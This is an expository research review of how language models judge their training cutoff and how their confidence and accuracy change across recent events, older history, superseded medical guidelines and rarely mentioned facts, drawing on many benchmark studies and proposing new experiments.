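A model would tend to give too early a cutoff if it estimates the date from how much training text covers each year, since the last year is covered least. The early dates could also come from imitating ChatGPT. September 2021 was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and several later models give the same month. The web must contain many copied conversations in which ChatGPT gives that date. A model may also encode the current year more accurately than it states it.

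The cutoff date these models give is a poor guide to how they answer questions. Grok-4 gave late 2023 but answered questions about most of 2024 very well. GPT-OSS-120B gave 2021 but attempted two-thirds of the questions about events after September 2023.

### Sensed ignorance or a rule about dates

A model might refuse a question about March 2025 because it fails to recall the event, or because post-training has taught it to decline questions about anything after a certain month. A test of recent news would give both kinds of refusal the same score.

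GPT-4o may follow such a rule. In LLMLagBench it refused 99% of the questions about events after October 2023, its reported cutoff. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it answered that it knew of no such meeting. When they told it in the system prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco. The rule seems to have kept the model from giving an answer it had learned. But newspapers had discussed the visit in October, and as Paleka and colleagues point out, the model could have guessed the date.

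Sonnet 4's refusals of questions about February 2023 to December 2024 probably depended on the questions themselves rather than on a simple date rule. It refused 47% of these questions, all about dates before Anthropic's stated cutoff, while a rule would have made it refuse all or none of them. A rule tied to April 2024, the cutoff Sonnet 4 gives for itself, should have produced a break in the refusal rate there, but PELT found none. The 95% refusal rate for questions about the period after December 2024 is less informative, since a rule and real ignorance would both produce it.

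One way to separate the two is to change the date in the prompt and keep the questions the same. A rule should move with the date, but the facts a model can recall should not. The test also needs control questions unrelated to dates, because changing the date can affect other answers too. *Dating the Model* (2026) changed only the current date in the system prompt, removed all randomness from the answers, and still found that outputs varied. Its tasks included school mathematics, programming and translation. A few extra refusals after a change of date could therefore be a side effect, unless the control questions show no similar change.

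Another way is to compare questions from the same period. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) uses 2,226 dated facts and models including GPT-5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2. It measures whether a model gets each fact right and, separately, whether the model claims to know it. Within each period $t$ it compares accuracy on the facts the model claims to know with accuracy on those it denies knowing, and it weights the periods by their size $n_t$:

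$$\text{gap} = \frac{\sum_t n_t\,\bigl[\mathrm{acc}(t \mid \text{claims}) - \mathrm{acc}(t \mid \text{denies})\bigr]}{\sum_t n_t}$$

If the claims depended only on the date, they would not separate known from unknown facts within a period, and the gap would be about zero. A positive gap means the model can tell to some extent which individual facts it knows. The paper title's blunt verdict on the models' self-knowledge covers both denying knowledge that the model has and claiming knowledge that it lacks, but only the second leads to confident errors.

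A third test would ask about invented events, such as who won a 2015 by-election that never took place. A model that can detect gaps in its knowledge should decline to answer, while one that only checks the date would have no reason to, since 2015 is before its training cutoff.

### Events after the cutoff test forecasting

The questions in LLMLagBench require names, dates and details that are hard to guess, so a model should answer "I don't know" when an event is missing from its training data. Most studies that measure confidence around the cutoff use yes-or-no questions instead. A model with no information about an election can still give the incumbent a 70% chance because incumbents there usually win. If such forecasts come true 70% of the time, the model is well calibrated, which shows that it can judge how predictable events are but not that it can tell whether it has learned the outcome.

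The wording of a forecasting question can also reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues found that weak classifiers used such clues to score over 80% on yes-or-no questions from Daily Oracle, a benchmark generated from news articles.

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, avoided generated questions by taking 300 from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. All of them resolved after 1 October 2025, the latest cutoff Nel lists for the five models tested. Every model was overconfident:

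| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 69% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74% | 64% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 | 79% | 67% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 65% | 77% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82% | 66% | 80% |

The models did little better than answering "no" to every question, which would have been right 60% of the time. Their confidence was only slightly lower when they were wrong, so it was a weak guide to which answers were right.

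Nel reports calibration errors that look much worse than the results in this table. The largest, 0.395 for GPT-5.2, is probably an artefact of the scoring. The prompt asked for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes", but GPT-5.2 evidently gave its confidence in whichever answer it chose. It answered "no" 231 times, yet gave a confidence above 50% on 299 of the 300 questions. The scoring therefore treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". Comparing average confidence in the chosen answer with accuracy avoids most of this problem.

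Nel includes no questions from before the cutoff, so we can't tell from the results whether confidence fell at that point. The models were 5 to 16 points overconfident about events after the cutoff, and they might be just as overconfident about earlier ones.

### Comparing both sides of the cutoff

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can forecast a past event fairly if the prompt tells it to ignore everything after January 2023. They used nine models and 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with events from both before and after the training cutoff. The models could not forecast past events fairly, as the instruction closed only 48% of the gap between events before the cutoff and events after it.

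Each model's Brier score jumped at its own cutoff. GPT-5.1's rose by about 0.13 at September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by about 0.17 at the start of 2025. On questions from the last three months of 2024, which fall between the two cutoffs, GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136. On questions after both cutoffs, their scores were close, at 0.21 and 0.23.

Harder questions can't explain the jump, because human forecasters on Metaculus scored almost the same on the earlier questions (0.232) as on the later ones (0.243). The models averaged 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. Giving every question a 50% probability scores 0.25, so the average model did hardly better than this on events after the cutoff.

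The effect also depended on the subject. Even when told to ignore later knowledge, models scored 0.111 better on earlier geopolitical questions than on later ones, but only 0.010 better on earlier business questions. Li and colleagues suspect that models remember elections and wars better because the press covers them heavily. This explanation fits the link between frequency and recall, but nobody has measured the coverage.

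A Brier score can't show whether confidence fell along with accuracy. For a model that always has confidence $c$ and is right with frequency $a$, the expected score is

$$\mathrm{BS} = a(1-c)^2 + (1-a)c^2$$

A model with 87% confidence and 87% accuracy would have a Brier score of 0.11, the same as on the earlier questions. Its score could rise to 0.24 if both fell to 60%, as they might for a model with perfect self-knowledge. But the score would also rise to 0.24 if accuracy fell to 71% and confidence rose to 90%, in which case the model would not have recognized its drop in accuracy.

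Two of the paper's examples suggest that confidence falls at least some of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023, citing the parliaments that had already ratified. It gave a 67% probability that a country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025, based on the usual rate of signing. No country signed that month. But Li and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate a point, and they don't report average confidence by period.

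### Calibration before and after

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report calibration before and after the training cutoff. They turned 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions, such as whether a method would show a certain effect by a given month, or which of four approaches would solve a problem. For a sample of 500 results, they published three models' calibration error, Brier score and overconfidence.

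The multiple-choice questions are the easiest to interpret. Average confidence in the table is the sum of the accuracy and overconfidence that Wu and colleagues report.

| Model, and cutoff used | Accuracy, before → after | Average confidence | Overconfidence, in points | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, August 2025 | 85% → 82% | 85% → 82% | 0.3 → −0.5 | 0.040 → 0.041 | 0.114 → 0.133 |
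| Claude Sonnet 4.5, January 2025 | 77% → 72% | 72% → 71% | −5.1 → −0.8 | 0.074 → 0.040 | 0.166 → 0.202 |
| DeepSeek R1, July 2024 | 67% → 57% | 92% → 90% | 24.6 → 33.2 | 0.252 → 0.332 | 0.279 → 0.353 |

Only GPT-5.4's confidence fell about as much as its accuracy. DeepSeek R1 lost ten points of accuracy but only one to two points of confidence, so it became even more overconfident. Sonnet 4.5's calibration error improved after the cutoff because the model had been underconfident about earlier results, and its accuracy then fell closer to its confidence, which barely changed. This improvement is therefore not evidence of self-knowledge.

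These differences are small and come from small samples. GPT-5.4 had at most 123 questions after its cutoff, so the standard error on its accuracy there is at least 3 points, as large as the drop. On the full set of questions, accuracy fell by 3.8 points for GPT-5.4, 6.3 for Sonnet 4.5 and 3.0 for DeepSeek R1. Sonnet 4.5's training data may also cover some of the results counted as later, since it extends past the model's reliable cutoff of January 2025.

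The questions don't seem to test recall well, even for results from before the cutoff. GPT-5.4 answered about half of the yes-or-no questions correctly both before and after the cutoff. It may not have learned these papers, or the wording ("By December 2025, will a method show...") may have led it to forecast rather than recall. Either way, if a model's accuracy hardly changes across the cutoff, its confidence needn't change much either.

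The yes-or-no results also need care because the answer to every original question is "yes" and the answer to every altered version is "no", so a model that leans towards one answer does well on one set and badly on the other. With the two sets weighted equally, overconfidence fell after the cutoff from 20 points to 14 for GPT-5.4 and from 23 to 16 for Sonnet 4.5, and stayed near 9 for DeepSeek R1. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5 happened to be slightly more accurate on the later questions, and their confidence hardly changed.

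Wu and colleagues also let the models search the web, either without restriction or only for pages from before the cutoff. On multiple-choice questions about results from after the cutoff, unrestricted search raised DeepSeek R1's accuracy from 57% to 76% and cut its overconfidence from 33 points to 17. Searching only older pages raised its accuracy to 64% and cut its overconfidence to 31 points. When GPT-5.4 searched only older pages, its accuracy fell from 82% to 77% while its confidence stayed at about 82%. Reading background material may have kept its confidence from falling along with its accuracy, although a change of this size could be chance.

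Free search had a worse effect on altered claims. For those dated after the cutoff, GPT-5.4's overconfidence rose from 21 points to 51. On one altered question about chemical catalysts, the model found the right paper but answered "yes", overlooking a limit on particle size that the question writers had added.

### Dating economic snapshots

Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) accidentally tested a much newer model, gpt-6-luna, in *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*. They used the model to simulate how households react to economic news. If it could recognise the month from the news alone, it might remember the survey result it was supposed to predict. To check for this, they showed it an undated snapshot of each of the 147 months from July 2014 to September 2026, including petrol prices, interest rates, the stock market and front-page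 stories, and asked which month it was.

The model named the exact month 81% of the time and came within one month for 145 of the 147. It missed the other two, August and September 2026, by four months each. These are the latest in the set, so Lin and colleagues infer that the training data ended before the autumn of 2026. The model's average stated confidence was 98%, which is about right for answers within one month but too high for the exact month.

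Whether its confidence fell for the last two months is the interesting question, and the average can't answer it. If the model had given those two months a confidence of zero, it would have needed an average of only 99.3% on the rest:

$$\frac{2 \times 0 + 145 \times 0.993}{147} \approx 0.98$$

The average would be the same if the model had given every month 98%, so it can't show whether the model recognised at once that it had never seen these months or did not recognise this at all. Because Lin and colleagues asked for a confidence with each answer, a breakdown by month would distinguish the two.

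## Tests on older history

In one large test of historical knowledge, several models did better on the Stone Age than on the last five centuries, even though fewer records survive from earlier periods.

### Higher scores on earlier societies

*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on about 36,000 entries from the Seshat Global History Databank, where historians and research assistants have recorded traits of past societies since 2011. The test covers more than 600 societies, most of them between 4000 BCE and 1850 CE.

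Each question names a society, a range of dates and a trait, such as battle axes or hereditary elites. The model chooses from "present", "absent", "inferred present" and "inferred absent". The inferred answers are for cases with little or no direct evidence, when indirect evidence suggests that the trait was present or absent.

"Present" is the right answer to 47% of the questions, so a model could get 47% by always choosing it. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage. It takes the share of right answers separately for each of the four possible correct answers and averages the shares:

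$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{c_k}{n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of questions whose correct answer is $k$, and $c_k is how many of those the model got right. Always giving the same answer scores 25%, as does random guessing. The models scored between 33.6% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 46.0% (GPT-4 Turbo). Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page lists their plain accuracy, which ranged from 39% to 53%. Two of the seven models would have had higher plain accuracy if they had answered "present" every time.

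| Period | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B | Average of seven models | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8000–6000 BCE | 55.3% | 40.7% | 55.8% | 45.1% | 349 |
| 3500–3000 BCE | 53.5% | 48.6% | 47.6% | 45.0% | 464 |
| 1500–1000 BCE | 52.5% | 48.3% | 41.8% | 42.6% | 1,830 |
| 0–500 CE | 45.5% | 46.3% | 40.0% | 40.4% | 3,570 |
| 1000–1500 CE | 43.8% | 43.0% | 38.1% | 38.5% | 7,343 |
| 1500–2000 CE | 38.7% | 39.7% | 35.0% | 35.7% | 6,604 |

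GPT-4o fits the pattern less well, since it did best on 2000–1500 BCE. But all seven models did worse on 1500–2000 CE than on any earlier period back to 3500 BCE. The larger number of recent questions doesn't seem to be the reason. The Complexity Science Hub, which led the study, gives the Basin of Mexico as an example in its summary, *Can ChatGPT Pass a PhD-Level History Test?* The database has about as many entries for that region in 5000 BCE as in 1000 BCE, yet GPT-4 Turbo did better on the earlier years.

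### Guessing what early societies lacked

Many questions about very early societies don't require knowledge of the particular society. One worked example in the prompt is whether a society of 7800–7200 BCE had written fiction. The answer is "absent", and the evidence given is that the first cities arose thousands of years later. Anyone who knows roughly when writing began could answer this without having heard of the society. By 1600 CE, some states had a given kind of court, tax or officer and others did not, so the model has to know the particular state. Hauser and colleagues also suggest that models struggle with the complexity of more recent history.

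The inferred answers complicate this explanation. Another worked example is whether a society in south-western Iran had specialised government buildings around 5000 BCE. The evidence is again that they came later, but here the correct answer is "inferred absent". A model could understand both societies equally well and still fail to guess which label the database's compilers chose. If the label is harder to guess for some periods than for others, scores will differ between periods for reasons unrelated to historical knowledge.

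However, the inferred answers can't explain why the scores were low overall. When Hauser and colleagues scored the models only on "present" and "absent", the best balanced accuracy was 63.2%, where guessing gives 50%. The prompt may also have lowered the scores somewhat, because its general instructions use the letter B for "absent" while the questions use it for "inferred present".

The results by region only partly fit the idea that models do worse where there is less training text. GPT-4 Turbo scored 49.2% on Latin America, 44.4% on Europe, 42.6% on Sub-Saharan Africa and 38.0% on Oceania. The other more advanced models also did worst on the last two regions. On the Ghanaian coast, GPT-4 Turbo scored 25.2%, no better than chance. But no model did best on Europe, which has been studied more than almost anywhere else. Period may also partly explain Oceania's low score. People settled much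 of the region late, so many of its questions probably concern recent centuries, on which GPT-4 Turbo scored 38.7% worldwide.

These scores are weak evidence about current models. Hauser and colleagues ran the test in August 2024, and Stanford AIMS Lab's page still lists only the original seven models. Complexity Science Hub planned to test newer ones such as o3. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI in the sciences, reports that researchers had not systematically tested reasoning models on historical tasks.

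### Economic statistics from the 1940s onwards

When the answer is an exact number, general knowledge of the period helps much less. In *Total Recall?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 3.5, without access to search, for quarterly economic statistics going back to the 1940s. They asked for each figure ten times and averaged the answers. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

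| Decade | Unemployment rate | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 |
| 1960s | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 |
| 1980s | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 2000s | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The error for unemployment was almost ten times as large in the 1940s as in the 2010s. Thin training text is one possible reason, but Crane and colleagues warn that the economy was also more volatile in the earlier decades. A model that has learned only the general trend will make larger errors when the figures fluctuate more. The table gives some support to this explanation, since both errors were larger in the turbulent 1970s than in the 1960s. If only the amount of text mattered, one would expect larger errors in the 1960s.

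The model's errors also suggest that it blends figures in two ways. The first is mixing different versions of the same statistic. Government statisticians publish a first estimate of economic growth and revise it later. When Crane and colleagues asked for the revised figure, a weighted average best described the model's answers, with a weight of 0.59 on the revised figure and 0.41 on the first estimate. When they asked for the first estimate, the weights were 0.34 and 0.66. If the first estimate were 2% and the revised figure 3%, the model would give about 2.6% when asked for the revised figure and 2.3% when asked for the first estimate, so it separates the two versions only slightly.

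The other way is to mix neighbouring quarters. To test for this, Crane and colleagues told the model to ignore everything after the quarter in question. They then checked whether its errors were related to the next quarter's growth surprise, the gap between actual growth and what professional forecasters had expected. From 1990 on, each point of surprise raised the model's estimate for the current quarter by about 0.16 points. For 1960–1989 the effect was 0.27 points. It appeared only after they controlled for current and past growth and for the forecast itself, and they call the evidence preliminary.

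The same model did worse on the last months before its April 2024 cutoff as well as on the distant past. Its errors for most of the statistics roughly doubled over the year before the cutoff, though this estimate rests on only a few quarters. Crane and colleagues suggest that this happened because books and academic papers about those months had yet to appear.

### Old facts and their replacements

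Models may learn the newer version of a fact better than the older one, as with revised figures and first estimates. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical guidelines. Their benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 multiple-choice questions, each based on a recommendation that a medical society changed between two versions of a guideline. The options are the current recommendation, the one it replaced, two wrong ones and "I don't know".

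Guan and colleagues first asked models about the current guideline, then changed the year in the question so that the old recommendation became the right answer. The models were 25% to 54% as accurate on the old versions as on the current ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 37.7%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 78.1% to 27.4%.

Age alone can't explain this drop. When Guan and colleagues looked only at current guidelines, models did better on those from earlier years. Performance declined gradually towards recent years, without a sharp drop at the training cutoff. Models therefore do better on a 2012 guideline than on a 2024 one if the older guideline is still in force, but do poorly on it if it has been replaced. This may be because later papers keep citing a guideline while it is in force, then switch to its successor. Guan and colleagues also suggest that newer guidelines appear less often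 in training text, though they didn't count mentions.

They also tested whether models know when a recommendation changed, by asking whether the old and new recommendations were valid in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 placed the change correctly in only 3.6% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no recognisable pattern. This standard is strict, since one stray answer among more than fifty could break a pattern. Still, a model that can't tell when a recommendation changed will probably struggle to know which years it is unreliable about.

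Models' errors can vary by century even when they are given the historical text, so such errors aren't always a sign of gaps in the training data. In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) gave six models passages from German weather records and asked how warm or cold the month had been, on a scale from −3 to +3. On average, all six rated passages from before 1800 too cold and later ones too warm. Removing explicit dates made little difference, although the old spelling would still have indicated the period. The drift was small, at 0.13 to 0.34 points per century, and the mix of warm and cold months in the sample changed after 1900.

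### What question writers choose to ask

School exams show a pattern closer to HiST-LLM's, with much newer models. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the Polish school-leaving exams in history from 2023 to 2025. The best two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 96%, while the average student scored 44%. All the models scored near the maximum on short questions about antiquity. They differed most on the twentieth century, especially the decades of communist rule in Poland.

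An exam can draw on only a small set of ancient events, and textbooks in many languages have covered those for generations. Questions on communist Poland may depend on details that few people outside the country have written about, even though far more documents survive from 1970s Poland than from all of ancient Greece. Almost all the models did worse on Polish history than on world history, by up to 10.8 points. Since Poland didn't exist in antiquity, the exam can't separate the effect of period from the effect of country. It also has only 112 short questions, spread over six periods.

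The total amount of text about a period is a poor guide to how well a model will answer a particular question. How often the text repeats the relevant fact matters more. Suppose an ancient period has a million documents about a thousand facts, and a modern decade has a hundred million documents about ten million facts, with one fact in each document. The modern decade has a hundred times as much text, but each of its facts appears in only ten documents, compared with a thousand for each ancient fact. A model would therefore do better on the ancient period if a test sampled facts at random. Real coverage is very uneven within a period, so the results also depend on which questions the test writer chooses.

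The choice of questions can make a large difference even when the period stays the same. *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model from 2022, with two sets of questions on the years 1987–2007. The model correctly answered 75.6% of the questions on major events and 30.5% of those on details from New York Times articles. This 45-point gap is much larger than any difference between periods in HiST-LLM. If a test covers major events in one century and minor ones in the next, its results will mostly reflect the choice of questions.

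Historians can also write test questions only about things that left some trace. If all the records of a kingdom are lost, a test will have few or no questions about it. Any questions it does have will tend to be about the kingdom's best-known features, which makes poorly documented periods look easier than they are. Users aren't limited in this way and may ask, for example, who ruled Alodia in 1050.

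### A richer archive in the same century

One can separate the effects of age and documentation by comparing societies that existed at the same time but left very different records. In medieval China, for example, the Song dynasty shared the region from the tenth to the thirteenth century with two northern states, the Liao and then the Jin, which left far fewer texts. The Tang dynasty was older than all three but is much better documented than the Liao and Jin.

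*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, on 400 questions about China's imperial civil service examinations. Historians wrote the questions and about 27 scoring criteria for each, and DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers. The best models scored above 30 out of 100 on the Tang, Song and Ming dynasties. All models did worse on the Liao and Jin dynasties, often much worse.

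A lack of documentation explains the result much better than age, which should have made the models do worse on the Tang than on the later Liao and Jin. The evidence is still only suggestive, because Gao and colleagues didn't vary the amount of training text, and questions about the Liao and Jin may have been harder for other reasons. Their questions also lean towards the Qing, the last dynasty, partly because its records are so well preserved, so the scores for the Liao and Jin are probably based on few questions.

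### What happens to confidence

Researchers designed these tests to measure accuracy, and some of their prompts prevented models from showing doubt. Hauser and colleagues told models to answer even if unsure. When Crane and colleagues first tried their questions on Claude Sonnet 3.5, it often gave a range or failed to answer. They then told it always to answer and never to give a range. This suited their purpose, but the ranges and missing answers would have been useful evidence, because if they were most common for the 1940s and 1950s, the model had some sense of where its knowledge was weak.

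The same study asked the model each question ten times, which gives some evidence on confidence by period. For years before 1990, the model's inflation figures were often half a point to a full point too high, but the ten answers still agreed closely. Someone who used agreement as a measure of confidence would have had little warning of the error.

The figures for economic growth support the same conclusion. The ten answers for a quarter had a standard deviation of 0.79 points, averaged over all decades. The typical error of their average was 1.07 points in the 2010s, 3.68 in the 1950s and 4.37 in the 1940s. The answers may have varied more for the early decades, but they would have had to vary several times as much to match the errors. Agreement was still of some use as a sign of accuracy, since the answers varied considerably for industrial production, which had the largest errors.

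HiST-LLM could also provide evidence, because choosing "inferred present" over "present" involves judging how good the historical evidence is, which is close to knowing where the record is thin. GPT-4o chose the inferred answers much more often than they were correct, which could be useful caution or just a habit. Hauser and colleagues released their results, so it may be possible to check whether GPT-4o chose these answers more often for societies with poorer evidence.

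Guan and colleagues let models answer "I don't know", and the models used the option at very different rates. GPT-4o chose it for 37% of the questions about current guidelines, GPT-5 for 2.5% and GPT-4.1 for none. When GPT-4o did pick a recommendation, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5. This suggests GPT-4o was declining many of the questions it would have got wrong. These rates combine all the years. It would be more useful to know how much more often a model says "I don't know" when the question is about a superseded guideline.

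Invented detail is also a sign of misplaced confidence. Gao and colleagues deducted points for made-up sources and references and compared these penalties between models. Comparing them between dynasties would show whether models invent more about the Liao than about the Song.

### An experiment on confidence and the archive

A direct test would compare a model's confidence about societies that existed at the same time but are not equally well documented, such as the Song and the Liao, or the Byzantine Empire and Alodia in the eleventh century. Researchers would ask the same kinds of question about both societies, such as who held an office in a given year. They would use a model with public training data so that they could count the documents that mention each fact. The model would answer without search and could decline to answer. For each question, they would record the model's stated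 confidence and how well its repeated answers agree.

For a well-documented society $A$ and a poorly documented society $B$, the result could be summed up as

$$k = \frac{\mathrm{conf}(A) - \mathrm{conf}(B)}{\mathrm{acc}(A) - \mathrm{acc}(B)}$$

The ratio $k$ is 1 if confidence falls as much as accuracy and 0 if the model is equally confident about both societies. In the earlier example of the 1990s and the last three months before the cutoff, $k$ would be 0.5. The ratio does not measure overall overconfidence, which would show in the gap between confidence and accuracy for each society. With 400 questions per society, the standard error of the accuracy difference would be about 3 percentage points.

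Comparing a model's confidence about the Tang and the Liao would test whether it follows a simple rule about dates. A model trained only to be more cautious about the distant past would be less confident about the Tang, which is older, whereas one whose confidence tracks how much it knows would be less confident about the Liao.

The test should also include questions that no surviving source can answer. Seshat already records which traits of a society are unknown or disputed, but HiST-LLM used only entries that fit one of its four answer choices. The unknown entries could supply questions whose correct answer is that nobody knows. Researchers could then count how often a model invents an answer and check whether it does so more often for societies with poor records.

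## Whether confidence follows how often a fact appears in training

Tests with dated questions mostly measure accuracy, but several studies of common and rare facts also record confidence. These studies are relevant because most facts about a period with little coverage are rare in the training text. A model that stays confident about rare facts will probably stay confident about such periods too.

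### Accuracy falls faster than confidence

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six models who directed 10,964 films, who performed 2,157 songs and where 13,309 basketball players were born. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, all post-trained and now old. Confidence was measured as the average probability of the answer's tokens.

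The films were better known than the players. The last column of the table gives the ratio $k$ from the proposed experiment on the Song and the Liao, calculated here as the drop in confidence from films to birthplaces divided by the drop in accuracy.

| Model | Films: accuracy, confidence | Birthplaces: accuracy, confidence | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94%, 99% | 35%, 79% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72%, 90% | 13%, 60% | 0.52 |
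| Qwen2 7B | 40%, 82% | 10%, 75% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21%, 75% | 4%, 79% | −0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 47%, 88% | 7%, 82% | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 44%, 88% | 8%, 80% | 0.22 |

Confidence usually fell, but at best by about half as much as it should have. The comparison is rough because directors and birthplaces are different kinds of answers. Averaging over tokens also inflates the confidence measured for long names, because once a model has written "Los", it gives "Angeles" a probability close to 1.

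Stated confidence can vary even less. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, recommend items from catalogues of films, local businesses and toys. Of the films they named, 97–99% were in the catalogue, but only 39–51% of the toys were. Average confidence stayed between 67% and 86% for every model and catalogue, so the models were underconfident about films and 24 to 43 points overconfident about toys. Ravikumar suspects that they were rating how good each recommendation was, not whether the item existed, which makes this weaker evidence about self-knowledge.

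Rarity in training may not be the only cause of overconfidence. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Confidence may respond too little to difficulty of any kind, in which case models would be overconfident about periods that rarely appear in training, as they would be on other hard questions.

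### Wrong answers that are better known than the right ones

Ni and colleagues also examined the models' wrong answers. They measured the popularity of the question's subject, and of each answer, by how many language editions of Wikipedia have a page on it. They measured how strongly the subject and answer are linked by counting the Wikipedia documents that mention both.

When the five open-weight models got a player's birthplace wrong, they named a more popular place than the correct one in 69–79% of cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo's wrong answers tended to be big cities. They had pages in a median of 186 languages, compared with 75 for the correct cities, and its 8,667 errors named only about 1,150 different places.

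The pattern is weaker for films and songs, where 44–64% of the open-weight models' wrong answers were more popular than the right ones. Picking at random from the correct answers to other questions would give about 50%. The directors GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly named were more obscure than the right ones (a median of 5 languages against 21), though it made few such errors. The bias towards popular answers seems strongest where models know least, so it may be worse for periods that training data covers thinly.

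Confidence in wrong answers about films and songs also rose with the number of documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. The rank correlations, controlling for the two popularity measures, ranged from 0.14 to 0.66. This pattern would favour mistakes such as naming a film's producer as its director. The effect was as strong in larger Qwen2.5 models as in smaller ones. It disappeared for birthplaces, probably because Wikipedia so rarely mentions a player and a city together that the counts hardly vary.

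### How much the counts help

Ni and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict, from the model's confidence and the three counts, whether an answer was right. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 77% to 25%, and ECE fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

Most of that gain has little to do with popularity. The same network reached an ECE of 0.052 when given only the model's confidence, because it learned to scale that confidence down. The counts improved discrimination between correct and incorrect answers. Adding the count of shared documents raised AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877 and improved the Brier score from 0.158 to 0.123.

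The rescaling network also worked less well on a kind of question it had not been fitted on. Its expected calibration error was 0.147, compared with 0.041 on the kind it had been fitted on. A correction fitted on well-covered periods might likewise work less well on periods with little coverage.

These results are correlations, and the counts stand in for training frequency because the developers of these models haven't published their training text. Such stand-ins are least reliable for rare subjects. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens behind the OLMo 3 models. Wikipedia page views, a similar measure of popularity, had an average rank correlation of 0.76 with those mentions. Among the rarest 200 subjects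 of each type, the average was only 0.10, and the correlation for people and places was about zero. Some of that drop is expected from the narrower range.

The same study offers some evidence that a model can estimate how often a subject appeared in its training data. When OLMo 3.1 32B judged which of two subjects was more popular, the resulting ranking correlated with training mentions at 0.80 overall and 0.31 among the rarest subjects, in both cases more closely than page views did. These judgments may have reflected how the names sounded. The model also may not use such estimates when it answers a question. In Ni and colleagues' test, the models' own popularity estimates improved the separation of right from wrong answers much less than the Wikipedia counts did.

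### A famous namesake

Suppose a Prince Frederick II ruled a small state called Varnia in the 1050s, and the only surviving records of him are two charters. A user asks what Frederick II of Varnia is best known for. The model answers that he regained Jerusalem by treaty, but it was Frederick II, the Holy Roman Emperor, who did that in 1229.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, studied this kind of mistake by training small models from scratch on artificial facts. The facts came in pairs that shared most of their wording but had different answers, and one of each pair appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. The models tended to give the common fact's answer to the rare fact's question. The rate of such errors, relative to how well the model had learned the common fact, rose with the logarithm of the frequency ratio $P$:

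$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants. Errors also rose when the shared wording was longer compared with the words that told the two facts apart. Every training statement was true, so false text can't explain the errors.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the model falls back on the shared wording and neglects the rest. In the invented case, let $n_A$ be the number of documents about the emperor and $n_B$ the number about the prince, and let $w$ be the weight the model gives to the words "of Varnia". If every document about the emperor mentions Jerusalem, a crude estimate of the model's confidence in its wrong answer is

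$$c \approx (1-w)\,\frac{n_A}{n_A+n_B}$$

With 100,000 documents about the emperor and 20 about the prince, the emperor's share is 0.9998. A model that ignores "of Varnia" would give Jerusalem a probability close to 1, and one that gives the phrase half the weight would still give Jerusalem 50%. Removing ten of the documents about the prince would not lower these figures. The confidence comes from the documents about the emperor, so it reflects how well the training data covers the thirteenth century, although the question is about the eleventh. Overconfidence would be less of a problem for a prince with an unusual name, because no single wrong answer would get so much of the probability.

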